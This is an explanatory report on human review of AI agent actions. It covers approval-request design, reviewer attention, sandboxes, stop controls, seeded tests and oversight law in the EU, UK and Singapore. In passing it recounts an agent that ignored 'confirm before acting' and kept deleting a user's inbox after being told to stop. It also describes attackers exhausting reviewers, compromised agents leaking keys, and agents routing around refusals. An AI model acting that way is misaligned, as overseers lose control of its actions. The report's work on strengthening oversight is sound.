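One test of supervision is whether the reviewer can change what happens. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores objections. Refusing a single command comes close to a pseudo-option if the agent can get the same result with another command. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that software let people reject either one action or the whole approach. Powerlessness may also affect how people see their role. *Don't blame me* (2026), a drone study, found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one.

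A supervisor needs to recognise danger and know what to do about it, and when. She may see that a database job has gone wrong, for example, but not know whether interrupting it halfway would make things worse. She needs only enough knowledge to choose an action that reduces the risk.

An ordinary person should be able to pay attention for as long as the job lasts. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. They count this as a lack of self-control, but the remedy is to redesign the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to stimulating work and a degree of autonomy. An employer should count how many requests each reviewer gets per hour and find out what other work the reviewer has.

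A reviewer may have an incentive to approve actions she should question. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to pick the best candidates and also check the selection for unfairness, and who may neglect the second duty for the sake of the first. Most people who supervise agents have a similar conflict, because they want the task finished. A reviewer who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system may also let a doubtful action through to avoid the paperwork.

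On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for reducing the risk. So an employer who gives a reviewer no working controls, no information or no time can't fairly blame her for what gets through.

### Which actions deserve a person

No reviewer can meet these conditions for hundreds of requests a day, so someone has to choose which actions to send for review. Published rules mostly sort actions by their possible consequences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent ask when its estimated chance of success is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions by reversibility and impact, then blocks the worst, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research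 Priorities* adds the sensitivity of the action as a criterion.

The value of asking also depends on how likely the reviewer is to catch the problem. Asking pays when

p × L × q > k

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it goes ahead, q is the reviewer's catch rate and k is the cost of asking. Suppose the loss would be $50,000, the catch rate is the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment, and asking costs $1, which is one minute of a reviewer who costs $60 an hour. If one action in 1,000 is harmful (p = 0.001), each request averts an expected loss of $6.80 and is worth making. If one in 100,000 is harmful (p = 0.00001), it averts about $0.07, and asking wastes 93 cents.

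The break-even point is p = k / (L × q), here about one harmful action in 6,800. If the catch rate falls to 5%, it rises to one in 2,500. A less attentive reviewer should therefore get fewer requests, reserved for more dangerous actions. Sending her more requests because she misses so much would use up her time on actions where she can do little good.

The formula assumes that a refusal stops the action and that L includes only the loss a refusal would prevent. If the user can restore a deleted file in a minute, L is the value of that minute, not of the file. The formula also leaves out wrongful refusals. If reviewers refuse 3% of harmless actions and each of these refusals wastes $20 of work, each request for approval costs about 60 cents more on average.

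The hardest number to estimate is p. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan had a language model play three reviewers and classify 125 agent actions by risk. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer classed 87 actions as safe, and the cautious one classed 45 as safe. Real people might agree more or less than the simulated reviewers, but precise estimates of p are unrealistic. In the example, though, the two chances of harm differ by a factor of 100, so even a rough estimate would lead to the right decision.

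A different rule applies when the person takes over a decision instead of just vetoing it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives one for an agent that can hand its task to a more capable "senior" agent. If b is the chance that the first agent is right, q the chance that the senior is right and γ the cost of handing over, then at the last step handing over pays when

(q − b) × L > γ

Letting a senior expert decide instead of the agent reduces expected losses only if the expert is more reliable. Suppose the agent is right 99.9% of the time, the expert is right 99% of the time, and a wrong decision loses $50,000. Letting the expert decide would then increase the expected loss by $450 per decision. A veto can still help in that situation if the expert rarely refuses good actions, because she prevents some harm even if she misses most dangerous ones.

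Asking a person takes up the agent's time as well as the reviewer's, because the agent has to wait for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) examines this in a mathematical model in which an agent can search for an answer itself or ask a person with limited attention. Asking becomes a better option if the agent has useful work to do while it waits. One more unit of such work raised the optimal number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings where the agent could repeat its search. Letting the agent withdraw a question it no longer needed cut the model's average costs by between 1.9% and 6.6%. But in 19% to 40% of settings it also led to more human answers, because asking had less of a downside. A product that makes it easier for agents to wait could therefore give reviewers more work.

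### How extra requests weaken the others

The simple rule treats each request separately, but q falls as requests multiply. An additional request is worth making only if

p × L × q > k + (fall in q) × (expected loss behind all the other requests)

Suppose a reviewer gets 50 requests a day, each with an expected loss of $50 if she doesn't look, or $2,500 in total. If she catches 17%, she averts $425. A cautious manager then adds 50 requests about much safer actions, each with an expected loss of 50 cents, and her catch rate falls to 13.6%. She now averts about $343 a day. Each added request costs $1 of her time and about $1.70 in losses she would otherwise have averted on the original 50. These catch rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how far the rate falls with each additional request.

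Turan's simulation follows the same logic. His reviewer is perfect up to a set number of requests, her capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until she catches only 20% of dangerous actions. With a capacity of 25, she missed 57% of the dangerous actions when the software asked for approval of every action, and 42% when it asked only about the riskiest 64%. With a capacity of 50, asking about the riskiest 72% worked best, reducing the miss rate from 39% to 22%. Turan points out that this pattern follows from his assumption about fatigue. He also chose mostly hard cases, so neither the miss rates nor the best shares apply to ordinary work.

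He also simulated an attacker who hides one harmful action among routine ones. When the software asked for approval of 88% of the routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 routine actions. When it asked for approval of 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions. Asking less often preserves some of the reviewer's attention, but a persistent attacker can still exhaust it.

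### Measures that reduce the need for attention

An organisation can also make the reviewer's task easier, or make her mistakes less costly. Each measure below addresses a particular failure.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access and sandboxes | The software doesn't ask, or the reviewer misses the danger | Fewer harmful actions are possible, and the software asks less often |
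| Reversible actions | Someone notices the harm only afterwards | The loss is smaller |
| Approval of plans | The reviewer has stopped reading single requests | She makes fewer decisions, about things she has opinions on |
| Delay before an irreversible step | The reviewer answers too fast | She can change her mind |
| Log that the agent can't write | The only evidence is the agent's own account | She can check its claims |
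| Working stop control | A refusal or an order to stop has no effect | The harm ends sooner |
| Independent second review | The first reviewer is tired or wants the work approved | Another person may catch what she missed |

#### Narrow access and sandboxes

The best-documented effect of sandboxing is a reduction in permission requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports an 84% reduction in the company's internal use. At that rate, a session that would have produced 100 requests produces 16, well short of the 50 after which Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. However, the 84% figure doesn't measure accidents, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it covers or what the agents were doing. Yan's experiment also suggested that fewer requests may not restore attention.

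A sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. An agent under an attacker's influence could use open network access to send out any login keys it can read, or open file access to change system files and escape from the sandbox. For the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic also keeps the user's login details for the code repository outside the sandbox, so even a fully compromised agent can't steal them. A separate program checks that the agent is sending code only to the branch the user has chosen before adding the real login.

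Sandboxing leaves gaps that are easy to overlook. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox for shell commands doesn't confine the agent's own file tools or the programs that connect it to outside services. Any sandbox with network access can also leak data the agent can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its own designs partly because of failures along permitted network routes.

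An agent's access can be very narrow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website whose agent can't publish a page or write to the live database. It can only submit proposed changes in a fixed format, so nothing goes online if a reviewer misses an approval request.

Standing rules can also narrow an agent's access, but only if they don't leave the decision to the user each time. In Yan's study, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who judged every action, and about 14 points less than an automated reviewer. Most of their rules required the agent to ask for approval, and participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. Rules that always blocked actions the task didn't need would have protected people better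 than rules that asked for approval.

#### Reversible actions, plans and delays

Tests of Zhong and colleagues' file system suggested that reversible actions often need no advance approval. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make clear which actions are reversible, so that people know where to concentrate. In a one-line request, a deletion that moves files to a holding area looks much the same as one that erases them.

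Approving a whole plan works well when its actions make sense only together, but long tasks also need later checks. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested checkpoints during the task with 48 people from a university. According to Salerno and colleagues, participants preferred these checkpoints to a single confirmation at the end. This preference doesn't show that people caught more errors, but checkpoints can let users stop an early mistake before the agent builds on it.

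A delay before the reviewer answers gives her time to form her own view. Sterz and colleagues cite research on AI-supported decisions in which people who had to think about a case for a while followed the system's suggestion less readily, but also liked the system less. A delay after she answers lets her take back an approval, for example by holding an email for ten minutes before it is sent. This should catch some hasty answers, as in the visual search experiments, but it won't help a reviewer who never understood the danger. The evidence comes from other kinds of task, so an organisation should test whether its reviewers use the extra time.

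#### Logs, stop controls and second reviewers

To check an agent's claims, a reviewer needs a log that the harness writes to a place the agent can't reach, and a practical way to compare the claims with the log. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking the agent's summaries against the log afterwards. They also suggest occasionally giving the agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it admits that it can't.

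A stop control should act on the software that runs the agent, because the model may ignore a typed instruction. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A stop control would end the process, cancel any waiting tool calls and withdraw the agent's access to her accounts. It would also do this for any subagents, which could otherwise carry on with the task.

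Adding a second reviewer has limited benefit. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%, and take twice the time. In practice, they may catch fewer because they overlook the same things or each relies on the other to look carefully. The second review is more useful if the second reviewer has different information, such as the log instead of the agent's summary, and doesn't know the first reviewer's decision.

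### Making reviewers think before they approve

Mitchell and colleagues want agent software to require more thought from its users. They propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that the software display questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. They base these proposals on earlier research on automation and decision-making and haven't tested them on people who supervise agents.

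Both ideas would help the researcher with the `old_exports` folder. Before the agent starts, she could list the data she must not lose. When the agent asks to delete the folder, the software could have her write down why that is safe. If she wrote that there is another copy, she could check in a minute and would discover that there isn't one.

Reviewers should have to give reasons for approvals, at least consequential ones. If only refusals need an explanation, approving becomes the easier choice, which is the problem Sterz and colleagues identified with reports on overrides. But writing reasons can become as automatic as clicking. Someone who has typed "needed for the task" forty times has probably stopped thinking about it, like the plant operators who wrote down numbers without noticing them.

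If writing a reason takes one more minute, it costs another dollar. By the formula, that is worth it for an action with an expected loss of $50 if it raises the catch rate by more than two percentage points. This seems achievable, given that more informative requests made a much larger difference in the four-interface study, though they also took people longer to read. For an action with an expected loss of 50 cents, the extra minute is never worth it, because even a perfect reviewer would save only 50 cents. The total time also matters. Written reasons would take only three minutes a day at three requests, but at 50 requests they would take 50 minutes, and reviewers would soon find a way around them.

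Other proposals concern the working day and the reviewer's role:

- Breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts limit how tired one person gets.
- Regular practice without AI keeps up the skills needed to judge the agent's work. An hour a week is 2.5% of a 40-hour week.
- The reviewer shouldn't benefit from approval, and her employer shouldn't set output targets that discourage close reading.

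Mitchell and colleagues point out that several of these measures still work when the reviewer's judgment is failing, which is a strong reason to start with them. They also require nothing extra for each request. But separating the roles is hard for someone working alone, who is usually both the agent's user and its only supervisor.

They also suggest tracking how reviewers behave. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or don't rise when the actions become more complex, reviewers may be paying less attention. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Tracking would also give reviewers an incentive to improve their review times without reviewing more carefully, for instance by waiting 20 seconds before clicking "allow".

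### What oversight costs

Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times) that banks should be able to explain which risk each human check is meant to reduce. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent.

The 70 to 75% figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* and is oversight's share of the variable costs, meaning what each additional run costs. The model's usage charges (tokens) make up only 20 to 25%. The figure excludes fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey also limits the estimate to one type of task, notes that usage charges are higher for work such as writing code, and doesn't explain how it arrived at the number.

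In another example from the same article, an agent that helps 2,500 new customers a year open accounts costs $10,000 to $15,000. Doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000, which suggests a variable cost of about $2 per customer. If oversight makes up 70 to 75% of this variable cost, it accounts for roughly a quarter to three-eighths of the total cost at 2,500 customers. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of runs in customer onboarding, so one review would cost between $7 and $15. This estimate is very rough because it combines figures from different examples, but it suggests that a proper expert review costs much more than the $1 assumed above, and that a bank should be more selective about what it sends to its experts.

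Oversight's share of the cost of a run can rise even when nobody does any more reviewing. If oversight costs 75 cents per run and tokens cost 25 cents, oversight's share is 75%. If the price of tokens then halves, the share rises to 86%. A high share therefore doesn't mean that a company spends too much on oversight. To decide whether a check is worth its cost, the company needs to know how much harm it prevents.

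### Seeded tests

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that the number of completed reviews doesn't show how thorough they were, which defects escaped or whether the human check changed any decision. Sterz and colleagues report that some critics of oversight rules want evidence that people can oversee AI effectively before anyone requires them to. An organisation can gather that evidence with seeded tests, which are harmless imitations of dangerous requests inserted among the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training.

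The organisation should base the tests on harms it fears, including actions that look routine and are dangerous only because of an earlier step. Each dangerous request needs a similar-looking harmless counterpart, since a reviewer who refuses both hasn't recognised the danger. The software must block the dangerous action even if the reviewer approves it. The tests should come at random points in a session, and each person should get several over time. Repeated tests can separate fatigue from differences between people, which Anthropic's single test per person can't do.

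| Measure | How to calculate it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Dangerous tests refused ÷ dangerous tests shown | It falls late in a session or for one type of danger |
| Wrongful refusals | Harmless counterparts refused ÷ harmless counterparts shown | It is close to the catch rate |
| Decision time | Median time from the request to the answer | It is the same for simple and complicated requests |
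| Time to stop | Time from the first harmful action to the agent's last | It is longer than the harm takes |

A drill measures how long it takes to stop an agent. Staff let an agent do something forbidden in a closed copy of the system, then record when someone notices, when someone with authority orders a stop, and when the last tool call ends. The longest delay shows what needs fixing. A faster stop button wouldn't have helped in the Hugging Face attack, for example, because staff didn't realise their own agents were responsible until a week after it was over.

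Seeded requests test only whether people notice danger that the software shows them. Testers can also submit a dangerous tool call in the closed copy to check whether an approval request appears. If one does, they can refuse it and watch whether the agent achieves the same result another way.

Frequent tests can also distort the results. If a reviewer handles 50 requests a day and 2 in 1,000 are dangerous, she sees a dangerous request about once every two weeks. Adding one seeded test a day would make them about 11 times as common. That may improve her attention, as more frequent cancers apparently did for the X-ray specialists, but her score would then overstate how well she does without tests. One test a week comes closer to normal conditions, but 60 tests would take her more than a year. At that rate, a team of 12 could complete them in five weeks.

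Reviewers should know that they will be tested, but not when, and should see their result after each test. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training get better at spotting them later. If managers use the scores to punish individuals, reviewers may protect themselves by refusing anything unfamiliar, which would show up as more wrongful refusals.

### What 60 tests without a miss can show

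Suppose the team refuses all 60 dangerous requests. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because a team that occasionally misses one can be lucky 60 times in a row. If the miss rate is m and the tests are independent, the chance of this is (1 − m)⁶⁰. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − m)⁶⁰ = 0.05

which gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. The team can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that it misses fewer than about 5% of such requests. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests. Supporting a miss rate below 1% would take 299 tests without a miss. With one miss in 60, the limit rises from about 5% to almost 8%.

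It takes far fewer tests to show that oversight is poor than to show that it is good. If a reviewer refuses only 2 of 10 dangerous requests, her true catch rate is almost certainly below 90%, because a reviewer who catches 90% would score 2 or lower less than once in a million times. An organisation that has never tested its reviewers can therefore learn a lot from its first ten tests.

The 5% limit applies only to dangers like those in the tests. Sixty tests with obvious deletions wouldn't show whether the team can spot a file of customer records with a harmless name. The limit is also an average across the team. If each of 12 people takes five tests, someone who passes all five could still have a miss rate of up to about 45%.

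The same arithmetic applies to the agent. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. In the $50,000 example, asking for approval costs more than it saves when fewer than one action in 6,800 is harmful. Establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 20,400 actions of the same kind with no harmful ones, and someone would have to check them well enough to catch a harmful one.

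## What the law requires, and who answers for a failed check

EU, UK and Singaporean rules on human oversight describe what a reviewer must be able to do, or how much influence she must have on a decision, but set no minimum catch rate. They leave organisations to show that she has that ability or influence. The strictest rules cover only some uses of AI, so a company can run an agent with a useless approval step without breaking any specific rule on oversight.

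### What Article 14 requires of providers

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Article 14 mainly binds the providers of high-risk systems. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must also enable the people assigned to that job to:

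- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last requirement could be hard to meet for agents, because an agent interrupted halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them in neither the old location nor the new one.

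The list mostly covers the reviewer's power and knowledge, with little about her attention. A reviewer can know about automation bias and still give in to it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe responsibility for reducing the bias as asymmetric. The provider has the explicit duty, but the deployer decides how many requests a reviewer gets and how long she has for each.

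The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

### What Article 26 requires of deployers

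Article 26 requires an organisation using a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

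The words "authority" and "support" matter most for approval requests. A reviewer whose manager overrules every refusal arguably lacks authority, and one who has twelve seconds per request arguably lacks support. The Act defines neither word, so regulators and courts will have to settle what they require. For a breach, the deployer, which here means the company and not the employee who answers the requests, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

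### When the duties apply, and to which agents

Neither article applies yet. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

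| Duties apply from | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services |
| 2 August 2028 | Systems built into products that EU product safety law already regulates, such as medical devices |

These duties generally don't apply to systems already on the market by then until their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, for which FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows a deadline of August 2030.

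Many everyday agents may never fall under Articles 14 and 26, because Annex III classifies systems by their intended purpose, not by how much damage they could do. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can delete a live customer database, nor is a sales agent because it can leak a customer list. The same software can become high-risk if somebody uses it to filter job applications or decide who can get credit. A company that repurposes a general agent in this way can become its provider under Article 25, and must then meet Article 14 as well. Even within the listed fields, the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never those that profile people.

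A reasonable argument for limiting the duties to decisions about people's jobs, schooling or credit is that the people affected usually have no say in how the system works, while a company that gives an agent access to its own files mostly risks its own property. But customers are also at risk if the agent can reach their records, and the limit leaves out coding and office work, where approval requests are most common.

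### Whether a person really took part

Data protection law already applies to some of these decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan would normally have such an effect, but deleting `old_exports` wouldn't.

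The EU's data protection authorities say a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve" on each decision. Under their guidelines on automated decision-making, revised in 2018, oversight counts only if it is more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines aren't law, but they indicate how regulators read the article.

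The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given someone a poor score, and a lender had then refused them a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer properly for the score, because the lender often couldn't explain it and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision.

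The UK has since rewritten its version of the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

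| Rule | What it asks | What follows if the person's role is empty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Does the decision rest solely on automated processing? | The decision is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented |
| SCHUFA ruling | Does the later decision draw strongly on an automated score? | Producing the score counts as the decision, so Article 22 applies to whoever produced it |
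| UK Act of 2025 | Was there meaningful human involvement in taking the decision? | The decision is generally lawful if people can learn of it, comment, contest it and get human intervention, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records |

The EU and UK tests for the human reviewer's role are fairly similar, but the consequences of failing them are very different. If its reviewer rubber-stamps decisions, a company in the UK may only need to add safeguards, while in the EU it may have to stop making the decisions that way.

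All three tests leave a problem of proof. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. That is good evidence that the score mattered but, like a high approval rate, it can't show whether the lender's staff looked at anything else. A court would need to know what the staff had read and whether it could have changed their minds.

### Singapore's rules for agents

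Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database outside its assigned work. It also recommends that the software refuse by default if the reviewer can't be reached. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

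IMDA also advises organisations to audit their reviewers, and treats few refusals or very short response times as possible signs of rubber-stamping. Careless and careful reviewers can both have low refusal rates, so seeded tests would give an auditor better evidence.

Standing permissions return in one of the framework's own case studies. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, a person has to approve shell commands, but the approval then remains valid permanently for that project or command. This is the kind of allow rule that proved easy to misjudge. Tencent adds a monitor that can require fresh approval when a later command looks suspicious, so protection after the first approval depends on what the monitor detects.

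#### Two documents for banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has published two relevant documents that differ in legal weight. In July 2026, it issued *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) together with banks and financial technology companies. According to Charltons Quantum (2026), SAFR is based on the premise that agents increasingly act too fast for people to step in. It therefore puts a software checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution.

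Under SAFR, a bank's agent must declare a payment to a supplier before making it. The checkpoint then checks whether the agent is authorized to make the payment and assesses the risk. A routine payment might go through, while a large transfer to a new recipient might be referred to a person for review. The system keeps a record so that the bank can later examine what happened, hold someone accountable and repair the damage. This resembles binding an approval to exact arguments, but SAFR checks every action, including those no person sees.

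SAFR isn't binding. It is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it doesn't indicate what MAS will require later, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). MAS has also released open-source software that implements SAFR for companies to experiment with, according to Tan's *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (2026).

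The *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, which MAS issued on 7 October 2026, carry more weight. They set out supervisory expectations for all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, including human oversight in proportion to the risk. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that the first part takes effect in October 2027 and the rest a year later. Under MAS's general policy, breaching a guideline isn't an offence, but it can affect how MAS rates an institution's risk.

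The guidelines hold a bank accountable for the AI in its services even if another company built or runs it, as The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) suggests that the government may also tighten its approach outside finance.

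### 300 approvals a day

Suppose a recruitment firm in the EU buys an agent system in 2028, and an employee approves 300 of its actions a day from one-line descriptions, such as "Reject applicant 212: insufficient experience". Annex III of the AI Act lists filtering job applications, and a rejection probably affects the applicant enough to count as significant under Article 22 of the GDPR. If she were approving 300 changes to the firm's website code, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR would not normally apply.

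| Duty | Met on paper | Doubtful | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign a competent person with authority and support | The firm has named her and trained her | She may have too little time, or a manager who resents refusals | Her workload, and what happened after earlier refusals |
| Enable her to understand and interpret the output | She has the provider's instructions | One line doesn't show why the experience is insufficient | Whether she can explain a sample of rejections from the applications |
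| Enable her to remain aware of automation bias | Her training covers it | Knowing about it may not change what she does | Seeded tests with suitable applicants whom the agent has marked for rejection |
| Enable her to override and stop the system | The screen has both buttons | The agent may reject the applicant by another route | Trial refusals and a stop drill |
| Keep logs | The firm stores every approval | The log may omit what she saw | An attempt to reconstruct one decision |
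| Avoid a solely automated decision | A person approves every rejection | Her approval may be a token gesture | How often she opens applications and changes the outcome because of them |

Her timetable would be a good place to start. In the four-interface study, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a short description and 38.6 seconds with the user's restriction and a full log. 300 decisions would take about 80 minutes at the first speed and 3 hours and 13 minutes at the second. If the firm allows her one hour, she has 12 seconds for each applicant and can't plausibly read the applications. If it allows her half a day, the workload alone doesn't settle the matter.

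The one-line description is a more serious problem than the number. Unless she opens the applications, she can't consider all the relevant data, so the firm would struggle to show that she took a real part in the rejections. It would have a much better case if records showed that she regularly opened applications and caught planted mistakes.

Responsibility for the display depends on who chose it. If the product can show the whole application and the firm switched that view off, the firm is mainly at fault. If the product can only show one line, the provider has probably failed to meet Article 14. A British firm would face much the same question about her involvement, but could more easily keep the process by adding safeguards for applicants. A Singaporean firm would fall short of IMDA's advice to make the risk clear in each request, but the framework carries no penalty.

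### Legitimising a flawed system

The recruitment firm could also use her approvals to defend a bad agent. If applicants complained that the agent unfairly rejected older people, the firm could reply that a person approves every rejection. Ben Green warned of this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the official with the final say instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm.

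Green wants governments to shift from human oversight to what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human checks work. The public would review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

The AI Act partly answers the objection by also setting requirements for matters such as data quality and accuracy. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after those requirements are met. But it doesn't state how much reviewers have to catch, so Green's worry still applies if a provider supplies the right controls and nobody measures whether people use them well.

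Green's first premise also depends on conditions that organisations can change. People in the four-interface study, for example, refused more harmful actions when the request included more information. An organisation can give reviewers better information and more time, then test whether they catch more. This is a good reply to the claim that oversight can't work, but it leaves in place Green's central demand for evidence that a check works before anyone relies on it.

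### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that after an accident involving an automated system, the human operator, such as a reviewer, takes the blame even if they had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash, because taking the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

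One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system ordered a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor and made the accident worse, and much of the early blame fell on them. The light showed the order but not the valve's actual position, like an approval request that shows a command without its effect.

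Blame can fall on one person even when investigators find wider causes. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had neglected her job, but Uber had designed a job in which a driver's attention was likely to lapse.

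Defenders of approval steps reply that a named approver preserves accountability. Without one, the model developer, the software vendor and the employer can each blame the others. Wei You Pan similarly argues in The Business Times that a human checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the person rarely intervenes. A name in the log helps investigators reconstruct a decision and gives an injured person a starting point for seeking redress.

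But a name in the log doesn't show who could have prevented the harm. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware argues that accountability "follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". On that view, the manager who set 300 approvals a day and accepted the one-line display should answer for those choices, and the employee should answer for decisions she had the time, information and authority to make. The manager also needs the power to suspend the agent. Otherwise, the firm has only shifted the blame to a more senior person who couldn't prevent the harm either.

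Seeded tests, which plant mistakes for reviewers to catch, can help distinguish a reviewer's fault from a fault in the process. A reviewer who misses mistakes that her colleagues catch may be at fault, but if the whole team misses them, the firm should examine the requests and the workload before blaming the person who gave approval.
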